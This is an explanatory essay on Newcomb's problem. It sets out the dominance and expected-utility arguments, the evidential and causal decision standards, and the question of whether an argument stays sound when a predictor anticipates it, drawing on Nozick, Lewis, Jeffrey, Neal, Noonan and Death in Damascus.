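# Decision Arguments That a Predictor May Anticipate: Newcomb's Problem and the Premise of Unforeseen Use

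## Newcomb's problem and what a predictor can anticipate

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. A player takes money from one or both of two boxes after a predictor has rewarded or punished the choice it expects. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969 because two principles of choice that usually agree give opposite answers to it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

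### The boxes and the payoffs

In Nozick's version, both boxes are closed. The first contains $1,000. The second, which later writers call the opaque box, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) makes the first box transparent to simplify the explanation, which doesn't change the structure of the problem.

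The predictor first forms an expectation about your choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects you to one-box and leaves that box empty if it expects you to two-box. Then you choose, and nobody touches the contents in between. You know all of this, the predictor knows that you know it, and so on. Neal also specifies that you have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction. Most versions leave this condition implicit.

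| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick cared more about the predictor's record than about what sort of thing it is. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), the columnist Martin Gardner printed Nozick's restatement of the problem in *Scientific American*. In this version, the predictor might be God or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain. It has correctly predicted your choices in many other situations, and many other people's choices in this one, so you are almost certain that it has predicted your choice correctly this time too.

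Another rule stops you from escaping prediction by randomising. If the predictor expects you to base your choice on a random event, such as a coin toss, it leaves the opaque box empty. Neal finds this rule unmotivated and compares it to one that withholds the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

### The two standard arguments

Nozick gave an argument for each choice. With its principle of choice written out as a premise, the dominance argument for two-boxing runs:

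1. By the time you choose, the opaque box either holds the million or is empty, and your choice has no influence on which.
2. If it holds the million, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets you $1,000,000.
3. If it is empty, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing gets you nothing.
4. When one act does better than another in every possible state of the world, and neither act influences which state obtains, you should perform the better one.
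5. So you should two-box.

The expected-utility argument for one-boxing is shorter:

1. If you two-box, the predictor has almost certainly expected it and left the opaque box empty, so you will almost certainly get $1,000.
2. If you one-box, the predictor has almost certainly expected that and put the million in, so you will almost certainly get $1,000,000.
3. You should perform the act with the highest expected payoff, weighting each possible payoff by its probability given that you perform the act.
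4. So you should one-box.

Of the first 148 readers' letters that Nozick went through for Gardner, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The rest proposed some form of cheating or held that the set-up was impossible.

A player can accept all the factual premises of both arguments at once. The conflict is between their principles, premise 4 of the first argument and premise 3 of the second. One might try to resolve it by describing the game so that neither act is dominant. Schmidtz and Wright do this by dividing the possibilities into "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken" instead of by what it predicted. If the predictor is correct, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is mistaken, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields nothing, so neither act is better in both cases. The game therefore has a dominant act under one description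 but not the other, and something has to determine which description a player should use.

The clause about influence in premise 4 is meant to do that. Without it the principle is plainly bad, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as states that his studying does not affect.

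Many of Gardner's correspondents wanted a stricter clause, which would allow dominance reasoning only where the act is no evidence about the state, whether or not it influences the state. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is excellent evidence about what is in the box. Nozick had formulated this position in 1969 and then rejected it because of a case about inheritance. A man knows that his father is either S, who carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and disposes them to scholarship, or T, who didn't carry it. He would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father, so he goes into baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nothing the man does now can affect who his father was.

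Nozick had admitted a weakness in the example. The man should already have been able to infer from his liking for academic life whatever he would learn from his choice, so the choice may add no evidence. Nozick also warned against settling a hard case merely by producing an easy one that resembles it. Anyone who offers the parallel should also explain why the hard case is harder.

### The evidential and causal standards

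Behind the two arguments stand two general ways of evaluating an act. On the evidential standard (evidential decision theory) you judge an act by its expected payoff given that you perform it, using everything you know. On the causal standard (causal decision theory) you judge it by what it would bring about, holding fixed what it cannot influence. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, P(s) for the probability of s, and P(s | a) for the probability of s given that you perform a. Then, summing over the possible states:

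- Evidential value: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- Causal value: U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), where the states describe only things that a cannot influence

The causal formula is close to one by the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents alongside several rivals that give the same answer to Newcomb's problem. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the evidential quantity as the average payoff among the agents who in fact perform the act, and the causal quantity as the average payoff if an outside intervention made every agent perform it. He adds that an agent has to work from her own model of these averages, and that model may be wrong.

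In Newcomb's problem the states are the two possible predictions. Given all you know, let h be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing if you one-box, and f the probability that it expected two-boxing if you two-box. Then

- V(one-box) = h × $1,000,000
- V(two-box) = $1,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000,000

A predictor that is 90% accurate for both choices has h = f = 0.9. On the evidential standard, one-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so one-boxing is favoured by $799,000. The causal standard uses the same probability, p, that the million is already in the box for both choices. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If p is one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Changing p changes both values by the same amount, so the difference is always $1,000.

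The standards can clash even when the predictor is much less than 90% accurate. One-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever h + f exceeds 1.001, assuming each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, its accuracy only has to exceed 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong about what people would do, and at 0.6 one-boxing still has the higher evidential value, $600,000 against $401,000.

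However, "90% accurate" is ambiguous. As Schmidtz and Wright report, the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that it may naturally mean that 90% of the people the predictor expected to one-box did so, which does not imply that h is 0.9. An overall success rate of 90% does not imply it either. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker, one of the founders of the causal approach, on his first reaction to the problem, which was that surely almost everyone will take both boxes, so the predictor can expect two-boxing from everybody and be right about 90% of the time. Such a predictor has f = 1 and h = 0. One-boxing is then worth nothing, two-boxing is worth $1,000, and the two standards agree. They conflict when the predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers and the player has no private reason to think herself an exception.

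### The choice, the argument and the persuasion

A predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers without knowing how anyone reasons and without representing the dominance argument or any other argument. Neal describes one that sorts players into categories by such things as place of birth, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and that knows how often people in each category one-box. In one of his examples, 80% of players belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor expects one-boxing from everyone in the smaller group and from about 14% of the larger one, chosen at random. It then predicts correctly for about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. For a player who does not know her own group, one-boxing is therefore worth $770,000 on the evidential standard and two-boxing $231,000.

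A predictor might anticipate your choice, the argument that leads you to it, and your being persuaded by that argument. Of these, the payoffs depend only on your choice, except under the rule about randomising, where how you decide affects what the predictor puts in the box. Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture of defiance on behalf of free will. A follower of the dominance argument takes both because she sees $1,000 to gain and nothing to lose. A predictor that mixed up their reasons, expecting defiance from her and dominance reasoning from him, would still have correctly predicted that each would take both boxes, and so would have left the opaque box empty for each of them.

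A predictor can also anticipate an argument without knowing whether it will persuade. Anyone who has read Nozick has met both arguments, so a predictor can be confident that such a player will go over both and still not know which will persuade her. Several of Gardner's correspondents hoped to exploit something like this gap. If the predictor was still observing them when they first considered the problem, they would do their best to decide on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. The plan works against a predictor that reads only their first decision, but fails against one that also expects the later change of mind. Nozick commented that these writers gave the predictor too little credit.

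How much a predictor has to represent may depend on how accurate it is. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. Such a simulation would go through the argument step by step and accept or reject it as the player does, so it would cover all three objects of prediction at once. It would also change the problem. If a mind consists in its workings, whatever they run on, then a player who is deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and Neal concludes that in this case the causal standard favours one-boxing. A predictor that is right 77% or 90% of the time does not need to simulate the player. A good record of predicting choices is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has considered anybody's argument.

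### Predicted and foreseen

The predictor predicted your use of an argument if it expected that use, rightly or wrongly. It foresaw the use if the expectation was also correct. The same distinction applies to choices. In the right-hand column of the payoff table, the predictor predicted two-boxing. It foresaw your choice only in the lower cell, where you two-box and collect $1,000. In the upper cell, you one-box, so the prediction was wrong and you get nothing.

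If a predictor who is good at such things predicted that you would use an argument, you will probably use it, but the prediction could be wrong. If the predictor foresaw that you would use it, you will use it, because an expectation counts as foresight only if it is correct. This doesn't mean you are compelled to use the argument, since the predictor would have been wrong had you done otherwise. But it does restrict what you can suppose while you deliberate. You can suppose that the predictor predicted your two-boxing and still compare what both acts would pay, whereas supposing that it foresaw your two-boxing already includes supposing that you two-box.

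Denying that the predictor foresaw your use of the dominance argument leaves open what it predicted. It may have expected the argument not to persuade you and predicted that you would take one box, in which case the opaque box contains the million. Or it may never have considered arguments and predicted from your height and schooling that you would take both boxes, in which case the opaque box is empty.

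Many of Gardner's correspondents objected that the predictor would have expected the dominance argument too. If that objection is sound, the argument also needs the premise that the predictor did not foresee your using it (the premise of unforeseen use). Does a good argument for a choice need that premise? Could anyone facing the predictor be justified in believing it? And once an argument is widely known, can anyone judge it by how its past users fared?

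## Does the case for taking both boxes assume that the predictor erred?

Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner rejected the dominance argument because they took it to be a hopeless attempt to outwit the predictor. They pointed out that if you think of the argument and accept it, the predictor will almost certainly have expected you to, so you will find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000.

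Nozick replied that this "makes things too simple". Someone who uses the dominance argument also believes she will end up with only $1,000, and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

Prominent two-boxers describe themselves the same way. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, wrote that his side "did not plead surprise" at missing the million, because they knew what to expect. Stalnaker, in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980, written in 1972), made the point with a bet. Once you have taken both boxes, it is rational to bet that you won't get the million, though it would have been rational to bet that you would if you had taken only one. Stalnaker saw no reason to wish you had chosen differently, since a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not the facts. A two-boxer who hoped to outwit the predictor would bet on getting the million.

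### Outwitting and dominance

Two arguments with the same conclusion are easy to confuse here. The outwitting argument runs:

1. The predictor expected me to one-box, so the opaque box holds the million.
2. If it holds the million, two-boxing gets me $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets me $1,000,000.
3. So I should two-box.

A player who reasons like this expects to win $1,001,000. She has to assume the strong form of the premise of unforeseen use, that the predictor predicted the opposite of what she is about to do. The letters are a good reply to her, because if the predictor is usually right about people like her, premise 1 is probably false, and she has given no reason to think she is an exception.

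The dominance argument contains nothing like premise 1. It compares the two acts under each possible prediction, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases. Adding the strong premise would raise a two-boxer's expected winnings from about $1,000 to $1,001,000, but it would give her no better reason to take both boxes, because two-boxing would still pay only $1,000 more than one-boxing.

Defenders of two-boxing can sound as if they are making both arguments at once. *A Solution to the Predictor Paradox* (1976) recommends two-boxing because the thousand is available "whether or not I get M", where M is the million, and because "I might as well try for both". The first reason is a brief version of the dominance argument. The second suggests a hope of beating the predictor, which the dominance argument doesn't need. A note to the same paper replaces the million with a certificate of eternal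 happiness, with eternal damnation as the alternative, and raises the question of whether anyone would then have the courage to be rational. That question makes most sense if the two-boxer expects to lose the larger prize.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, accuses another philosopher, Burgess, of trying to outwit the predictor. Burgess held that a player can influence what the predictor detects by committing herself to one-boxing, which Slezak reads as a plan to commit to one box and then take both. He compares the planner to the servant in Somerset Maugham's story who flees from Death in Baghdad to Samarra, where Death has an appointment with him that night. A reliable predictor will likewise have expected the switch. This is a fair objection to any plan that depends on showing the predictor one intention and acting on another. But the dominance argument involves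 no such plan, and it applies just as well to a player who first hears of the game after the predictor has filled the boxes.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) describes a version of the game with no one to outwit. Two people in separate rooms are each offered $1,000, and each also gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the thousand. If the two think alike, each one's choice is good evidence of the other's, so each in effect serves as the other's predictor. Lewis would take the thousand however certain the two were of deciding alike, because taking it does not affect whether he gets the million. Two players who reason this way get $1,000 each, as they expected, and neither has to suppose that the other made a mistake.

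Some of Gardner's correspondents thought that being predicted was the same as being watched. Robert Heppe called the game "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". A. S. Gilbert likened it to a game in which you act first and an observer then tries to communicate your choice to a mind-reader in the next room. If somebody filled the box after learning your choice, one-boxing would help to put the million there, so the dominance argument's first premise would be false and the letters would refute that argument as well. Nozick answered that anyone who draws such a parallel has to explain why the two cases should be treated alike when one seems so much clearer. In reply to another letter, he imagined that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been staring through it for a week. The onlooker already knows whether the million is there, and nothing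 you do now will change what he sees.

Many of the correspondents favoured a stricter rule, which permits dominance reasoning only where the act is no evidence about the state. This rule gave them a better objection, because under it a two-boxer needs a premise about the prediction, though a weaker one than premise 1 above. She must assume that, given what she knows, her choice is no evidence about what the predictor predicted, which is the weak form of the premise of unforeseen use.

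### What two-boxing needs on the evidential standard

The evidential standard requires almost exactly this. Write s for the small prize and L for the large one, and recall that h and f are the probabilities that the predictor expected your choice if you one-box and if you two-box. Two-boxing is better when its value, s + (1 − f) × L, is greater than h × L, the value of one-boxing. Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives the condition

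f + h < 1 + s/L

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the right-hand side is 1.001. Lewis gave the same threshold in terms of the average of f and h. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. He noted that r may be somewhat more than 0.001 for someone who values each extra dollar less the more she has.

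The probability that the million is in the box is h if you one-box and 1 − f if you two-box. One-boxing therefore raises your probability of finding it by h − (1 − f) = f + h − 1. On the evidential standard, this increase is worth (f + h − 1) × L, and one-boxing costs you s. The condition for two-boxing to be better is that the increase is worth less than s. The table gives the evidential values for five pairs of beliefs that a player might hold.

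| f | h | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $801,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, one-boxing has the higher evidential value at any accuracy above 0.5005, the threshold given earlier. At 0.51, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, the evidential value of two-boxing is $19,000 less. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. Neal notes that it is 0.55 when the large prize is only ten times the small one.

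Now suppose that h is 0.9, so that if you one-box, the predictor probably expected it. Two-boxing is then better only if f is below 0.101, which means that if you two-box, there is more than an 89.9% chance that the predictor expected you to one-box. If you put that chance at 80%, you would be fairly confident that a two-boxer had fooled the predictor. But by the evidential standard you should still one-box, because your chance of the million is 90% if you take one box, and your expected winnings are $99,000 higher.

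Finally, suppose that your choice gives no evidence about the prediction. The probability of the million is then some number p whichever act you perform, so h = p, f = 1 − p, and f + h = 1. Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. The weak form of the premise is therefore enough to justify two-boxing on the evidential standard. It is slightly stronger than necessary, since two-boxing stays ahead as long as f + h is below 1.001.

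Despite its name, the weak premise of unforeseen use can be true of a choice that the predictor did foresee. Neal discusses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy graduate student appears on a game show built around Newcomb's problem. She tells the host that the predictor asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. Neal points out that she knows such students overwhelmingly favour two-boxing, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her f is close to 1 and her h close to 0, as in the last row of the table. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and remarks that she would otherwise have got nothing. The predictor was right about her, and two-boxing was still the better choice on either standard.

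So the correspondents were right that a player who judges acts by the evidential standard needs a premise about the prediction to defend two-boxing, but wrong that the premise must be that the predictor erred. On the causal standard she needs no such premise, because the probability that the million is there is the same for both acts and cancels out when she compares them.

### An unexpected argument for one box

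The case for one-boxing depends on the prediction being right more than the case for two-boxing does, because it includes the claim that if you one-box, the predictor has almost certainly expected it. Suppose a player has two-boxed in every similar game, but the night before this one she invents an argument for one-boxing that nobody has thought of before, and it persuades her. If the predictor went by her history, it expected her to two-box and left the opaque box empty, so she will get nothing, whereas a two-boxer who surprised the predictor would get the money in both boxes.

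Suppose she puts f at 0.95, because the predictor knows her habits, and h at 0.05, because it could hardly have expected her conversion. On the evidential standard, one-boxing is then worth $50,000 and two-boxing is worth $51,000. If she believes that nobody could have foreseen her argument for one-boxing, she has a reason not to act on it.

Neal shows the same difficulty by changing the game-show story. In the new version, the student has just begun her course after a career in military intelligence, and doesn't know what other philosophy students think of the problem. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is a sign of what they would do, and so of what the predictor expected of her. But she may think her background sets her apart. The predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers. If so, she has no good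 reason to think the million is 99% likely to be there if she takes one box.

One-boxing has the higher evidential value only if the prediction tends to vary with her choice. Suppose the predictor is 95% likely to expect one-boxing whatever she does, so that h is 0.95 and f is 0.05. She will very likely find the million, but two-boxing is still worth $951,000, compared with $950,000 for one-boxing. A new argument may leave the connection between her choice and the prediction intact, since a predictor can anticipate that she will one-box without anticipating her reason. The argument's novelty counts against it only to the extent that it weakens that connection.

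The evidential standard also makes Nozick's reply hard for a one-boxer to accept, as an argument by Lewis helps to explain. He imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the wrong choice by the evidential standard. Lewis argues that no such game is possible:

- If one-boxing were the wrong choice, the million would go to predicted one-boxers. One-boxing would then be excellent news about the million, and so the right choice.
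- If two-boxing were the wrong choice, the million would go to predicted two-boxers, and two-boxing would be the right choice for the same reason.
- If the two acts were equally good, neither would be wrong and the predictor would never leave the million. Two-boxing would then be $1,000 better, so they would not be equally good after all.

A causal two-boxer does not expect to surprise the predictor, though a one-boxer may think she does. On the evidential standard, an option is right if you expect it to pay much better than the other. A one-boxer who hears someone defend two-boxing will therefore naturally suppose that she expects to win the million, which she could do only by surprising the predictor.

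### Does the two-boxer have an aim?

It may still seem odd to choose an act while believing that people who choose the other one get a thousand times as much. Stephen Weiss, another of Gardner's correspondents, tried to reconcile the expected-utility and dominance arguments by suggesting that the first maximises expectation and the second maximises correct decision. Nozick answered that this does not explain why the correct decision is not the one that maximises expectation. Noonan (2015), in *Two-boxing is irrational*, raises a similar difficulty by asking what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. His target is the committed two-boxer, who has decided to take both boxes and believes that she will, but has not yet done it.

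Noonan argues that the two-boxer can only be aiming to get more than she would get if she were to one-box. She can't be aiming to get the most money, because she believes that she will get a million if she one-boxes and only a thousand if she two-boxes. She can't be aiming to get more than nothing either, because she must admit that she will get more than nothing if she one-boxes. So she can't describe her aim without mentioning what would happen if she did something that she isn't going to do.

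*Two-boxing is irrational* relies on a principle about aims that you can state only with a conditional about what would happen. Such an aim can justify an act only if, together with your beliefs, it gives you another aim that you can state without a conditional and that the act achieves. Noonan's example is a businessman obsessed with doing better in every deal than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes that his rival would have made $1 million. His obsession therefore gives him an aim he can state without a conditional, which is to make more than $1 million. This rules out the $900,000 deal but doesn't help him choose between the other two.

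The same procedure yields very little when applied to the committed two-boxer. She believes that the opaque box is empty, so she believes that she would get nothing by one-boxing. Her plain aim is therefore to get more than nothing. But according to Noonan, one-boxing achieves that too, because everything she knows about the predictor is still evidence that she will find a million if she one-boxes. The one-boxer's aim is to get a million, which she cannot expect to achieve by two-boxing.

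Noonan assumes that the two-boxer expects to find the box empty, and he objects that this leaves her with nothing to aim at. The objection in the letters is instead that she counts on the predictor making a mistake. Someone trying to outwit the predictor at least has an intelligible aim, to leave with $1,001,000, though she has little reason to expect success.

One reply is that the two-boxer aims to take all the money on the table, which one-boxing would fail to do. Noonan's *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option* rejects this reply because a player of Newcomb's game, by definition, wants only to gain as much money as possible, which is a different goal. The two-boxer will take everything that is there, but she expects it to be far less than she would get by one-boxing.

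Causal theorists can answer that the last comparison is between two different tables. The two-boxer Chloe argues this way with the one-boxer Erica in a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*. Chloe compares the acts in the situations she expects to face if she two-boxes. With a predictor that is 90% reliable, the million will be there in 10% of those games, so over many games she would average $101,000 by two-boxing and $100,000 by one-boxing. In the situations Erica expects to face as a one-boxer, the averages are $901,000 and $900,000, so two-boxing is again $1,000 ahead. Gallow concludes that a player's rationality shows in the wealth she creates, not in the wealth she ends up with. Chloe later has to revise her rule because it condemns both options in another game, but that problem doesn't arise in a game where one act is better whatever the prediction was.

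This explains what the two-boxer is after, but it would not satisfy Noonan's principle, because saying that she creates $1,000 still compares what she gets with what she would have got. A causal theorist has to reject the principle, and there is a good case for doing so. Stalnaker held in 1972 that deliberation compares what will happen if you perform an act with what would happen if you did something else. If that is right, people ordinarily choose by making such comparisons, which can count as reasons without first producing some further aim.

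Noonan's argument also depends on how one reads "she will get more than nothing if she one-boxes". According to Lewis, one-boxers rely on conditionals like "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers rely on conditionals about what would happen if they took only one. The first kind describes what the two-boxer should expect if she learns that she one-boxes, which would give her a reason to revise her belief that the box is empty. The second kind holds the contents of the box fixed. Since the two-boxer believes the box is empty, she believes that she would get nothing by one-boxing, so only two-boxing serves the aim of getting more than nothing. Noonan can insist on the first reading, but the two sides disagree about whether that reading should guide her choice.

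Some two-boxers defend their choice without the dominance argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the principle of choice behind that argument because they believe it has counterexamples. They argue for two-boxing from a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

Noonan himself accepts reasoning much like the two-boxer's in a case from David Hume. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each would benefit from the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow knows that his neighbour will not help him then, whatever he does today, so he leaves the neighbour to harvest alone. Noonan thinks this is unfortunate but rational, because the farmer has a clear aim, a day of leisure. The two-boxer has an equally clear aim, the $1,000 in the transparent box, and she too believes that pursuing it will not deprive her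 of anything she would otherwise have had. The relevant difference is that her one-boxing would be a sign that the million was there, while the farmer's helping would not be a sign that help was coming.

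## Which arguments survive the news that they were predicted

An argument is stable under anticipation if its conclusion still follows after you add the premise that the predictor expected you to accept the argument. The dominance argument is stable. A two-boxer can admit that the predictor probably expected her to use it, and her conclusion still follows if she learns that it did. In that case, the predictor also expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty, so two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. The outwitting argument is unstable because it starts from the premise that the predictor expected her to one-box, but a predictor that expected her to accept the argument would have expected her to two-box.

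An unstable argument may still be valid. Richard Jeffrey, in the chapter *Decision*, counts an argument about preferences as valid if its conclusion is true under every assignment of probabilities and utilities that makes its premises true. New information can't make a valid argument invalid, but it can make a premise false if the premise is about what is probable given what you know. Arguments about what to do usually have premises of this kind. An unstable argument has one that becomes false when you learn that the predictor expected the argument to persuade you.

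Stability also doesn't make an argument profitable. Although the expected-utility argument for one-boxing is the unstable one, one-boxers average $799,000 more than two-boxers when the predictor is 90% accurate.

The nearest idea in the literature is ratifiability, which Jeffrey proposed in 1983 as a condition on acceptable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the causal standard once you suppose you have decided on it. That supposition makes the matching prediction likely, whereas testing an argument for stability means adding the prediction as a known fact. Jeffrey later conceded that his criterion fails in some cases, but writers on causal decision theory still use it.

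### Deciding on two boxes and deciding on one

The averages that Chloe and Erica compared in Gallow's dialogue are also the causal values for a player who has made her decision. If the predictor is 90% accurate for both choices, two-boxing is worth $101,000 and one-boxing $100,000 to a player who has decided on two boxes. To a player who has decided on one box, two-boxing is worth $901,000 and one-boxing $900,000. The second player could gain $1,000 by changing her mind, while the first has no reason to reconsider, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

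The same holds for a player who is still making up her mind. Let q be her probability that she will take one box. Her probability that the million is there is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. Each percentage point she shifts towards two-boxing lowers the causal value of both acts by $8,000. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) uses the term "decision dependence" for this effect, in which an act's causal value varies with how likely you think you are to perform it. The effect is widespread, but in Newcomb's problem, unusually, it never changes which act has the higher causal value.

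### What a one-boxer loses by being told

One premise of the expected-utility argument for one-boxing is that the opaque box is almost certainly empty if you two-box. If you learn that the predictor predicted one-boxing, that premise is false, because the million is there whatever you do. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 by the evidential standard, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. A player who follows that standard would therefore two-box after hearing the news, which would make the prediction false.

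One answer is that the player isn't told what the predictor expected, and an argument for one-boxing can be good for someone who doesn't know this. Similarly, it makes sense to insure a house when you don't know whether it will burn down, even though you wouldn't if you knew it was not going to.

Confidence in her own choice doesn't give her the same news. If she is 99% sure that she will one-box, she should put the probability of the million at 0.892. But the probability given that she two-boxes is still 0.1, so the evidential values remain $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Neal notes that a player who leans towards one box may become surer that the million is there and so be tempted to take both, but he presumes that most one-boxers are immune to this temptation.

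If she learned instead that the predictor *foresaw* her one-boxing, two-boxing would have probability zero, because foresight is always correct. The usual definition of conditional probability doesn't cover conditions with probability zero, so the evidential standard could no longer compare the two acts.

The one-boxer's answer depends on the assumption that the probability of the million given each act stays fixed while she deliberates. Jeffrey questioned this with a model in which the player and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn. Each ticket is marked "1" or "2", for the number of boxes, and the player doesn't know the proportion of each. At first she treats every proportion as equally likely, so her own ticket is evidence about the urn and therefore about the predictor's ticket. If she draws "1", there is a two-thirds chance that the predictor drew "1" as well, and likewise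 for "2". One-boxing therefore raises the probability of the million from one third to two thirds, an increase worth far more than $1,000.

In Jeffrey's model, as the player deliberates, she becomes surer that the urn contains mostly one kind of ticket, so her own draw gives her less information. One-boxing raises the probability of the million by 1/(t + 3), where t measures how far deliberation has gone. Once t passes 997, this increase is less than 0.001 and two-boxing has the higher evidential value. If t is counted in thousandths of a minute, she prefers two boxes after about a minute's thought.

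In Jeffrey's model, a player learns what kind of person she is by deliberating, but a one-boxer can deny that her own deliberation tells her this. Neal's statement of Newcomb's problem rules this out, since nothing a player notices while deliberating may change how accurate she expects the predictor to be, given her choice. Even in Jeffrey's model, the player favors one-boxing until the moment of decision if the urn contains only one kind of ticket. Jeffrey found that "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". He concluded that Newcomb problems resemble Escher's staircase, whose steps make sense individually but not together.

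### One box when both are transparent

Some one-boxers would leave the thousand even if they could see the million. In a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts the million in one box only if it expects you to take that box alone when you see that it is full. Once you see the million, taking both boxes is the better choice by the evidential standard, so these one-boxers need another argument for leaving the thousand.

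Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, discuss only the version with an opaque box, but their account of one-boxing supplies such an argument. They hold that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. A two-boxer thinks the prediction would have been the same, and therefore wrong. A one-boxer doesn't believe she can influence the past, but she thinks the predictor would have anticipated the different choice too. If she applies this belief to transparent boxes, she sees the million and thinks it would not be there if she were to take both boxes.

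Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, leads to a similar result. As Neal describes it, you choose the output of your decision method everywhere it is used, including in a predictor's model of you. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about what players would do if they saw the million. Players who would leave the thousand then find the million 90% of the time. If they take the thousand when the other box is empty, they average $900,100, while players who would take both boxes average $101,000.

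These averages are a good reason to want to be someone who leaves the thousand. They seem a weaker reason to leave it once you can already see the million, since you would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. The one-boxer's belief about what would have happened is also implausible if the predictor works from height and schooling, because it would have had the same data if you had taken both boxes. Neal considers whether you might imagine that the earlier players on whom it based its predictions also chose differently, and calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". The belief is more plausible if the predictor simulates your reasoning in detail.

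The argument still survives being predicted, because a player who accepts it will one-box even after learning that the predictor expected her to. The dominance argument also survives, so this test can't settle whether to take one box or two. It does show that a one-boxer who would keep to her choice after hearing the prediction can't rely on the evidential standard alone.

### Death in Damascus

In some problems, neither standard gives a stable argument for any available act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the classic example in 1978. You are in Damascus when you learn that Death is coming for you. He works from an appointment book, written weeks ago, that names the city where he expects to find you. You can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and nothing you do now will change the book. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, with 1 subtracted if you travel, and that Death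 predicts correctly for 90% of people who stay and 90% of people who go.

| What you have decided | Probability that Death is in Damascus | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay | 0.9 | 1 | 8 |
| To go to Aleppo | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |

On the causal standard, neither act is ratifiable, because deciding on either one makes the other look much better. Staying is better on the evidential standard, because it is worth 1 given that you stay, while going is worth 0 given that you go. But this argument for staying fails once you learn that Death predicted it would persuade you. He is then waiting in Damascus, so staying is worth 0 and going is worth 9.

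If Death is less accurate, a decision can be ratifiable even though the argument for it is unstable. Suppose he is right only 52% of the time. Deciding to stay then raises the probability that he is in Damascus to just 0.52. Staying is worth 4.8 and going 4.2, so staying is ratifiable. The argument for staying is unstable because anyone who learned that the book listed Damascus would leave.

Neal quotes a related condition from Spencer and Wells, who want a theory of choice to rely only on quantities to which you have "stable access". This means that you can know which act maximises the quantity, and can still know it on the supposition that you perform that act. You have stable access to causal value in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing always has more of it, but not in Death in Damascus.

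If you are undecided, the causal values depend on how likely you think you are to stay. Let q now be the probability that you will stay and d the probability that Death is in Damascus. Then:

- d = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q
- Value of staying = 10(1 − d)
- Value of going = 10d − 1

The two values are equal when 10 − 10d = 10d − 1, which gives d = 0.55. Putting this into the first line gives q = 0.5625. At that point, you think you are slightly more likely than not to stay, and both acts are worth 4.5.

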